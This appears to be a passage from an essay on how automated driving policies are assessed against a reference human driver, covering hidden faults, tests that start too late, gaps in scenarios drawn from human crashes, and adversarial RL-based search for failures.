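The choice between those approaches could decide whether an unfamiliar but safe driver passes. A reference-driver test usually measures results, so the rolling policy passes if it avoids every collision that the reference driver avoids. A comparison of behaviour could fail the same policy because the careful drivers in the recordings all came to a full stop. Under the proposed guidance, one manufacturer could therefore approve a policy that another would reject. Where the law requires a full stop, the rolling policy fails under both approaches, and for good reason, because pedestrians may rely on cars to stop.

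I think the greater danger is that a machine can pass a comparison with a human driver despite having faults that people don't have. Because the reference driver reacts slowly, a machine that misread the situation and hit the pedestrian 12 metres ahead would still pass, even if its faster reactions meant it could have stopped in time. The requirement to be free from unreasonable risk could cover such a case, since it is hard to call a crash reasonable if the machine could easily have prevented it. But an assessor would have to look beyond the human comparison to notice the fault.

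A test can also miss a fault if it starts too late. Suppose a policy passes a parked van at 10 m/s and a child runs out 8 metres ahead. If the test puts the reference driver in the same position at the same speed, that driver cannot stop either, and the crash looks unavoidable. But a careful driver might have slowed to 5 m/s before reaching the van, and from that speed the reference driver stops in 5.8 metres. To detect the fault, the test would have to start earlier and model how careful drivers choose their speed, as well as their reaction time and braking limit.

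Scenarios based on human crashes have another gap because they mostly contain situations that people find difficult. Like KataGo, a driving policy might fail where people have no trouble, for instance by braking hard for a harmless shadow on an empty road. The reference driver would drive on, but nobody would have thought to include an empty road in the test. Asking whether the manufacturer covered all "reasonably foreseeable" conditions does not help much with a fault that no person would foresee.

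Testers could use the reference driver to search for such faults instead of only judging crashes afterwards. An RL tester would be rewarded for finding situations that the reference driver gets through safely and the system under test does not, much as Lee and colleagues compared two aircraft systems. This would include a system failure on an empty road with a shadow on it, since a human driver has no trouble there. The search would need a reference driver that can complete whole journeys and a simulator that reproduces whatever the system misreads.
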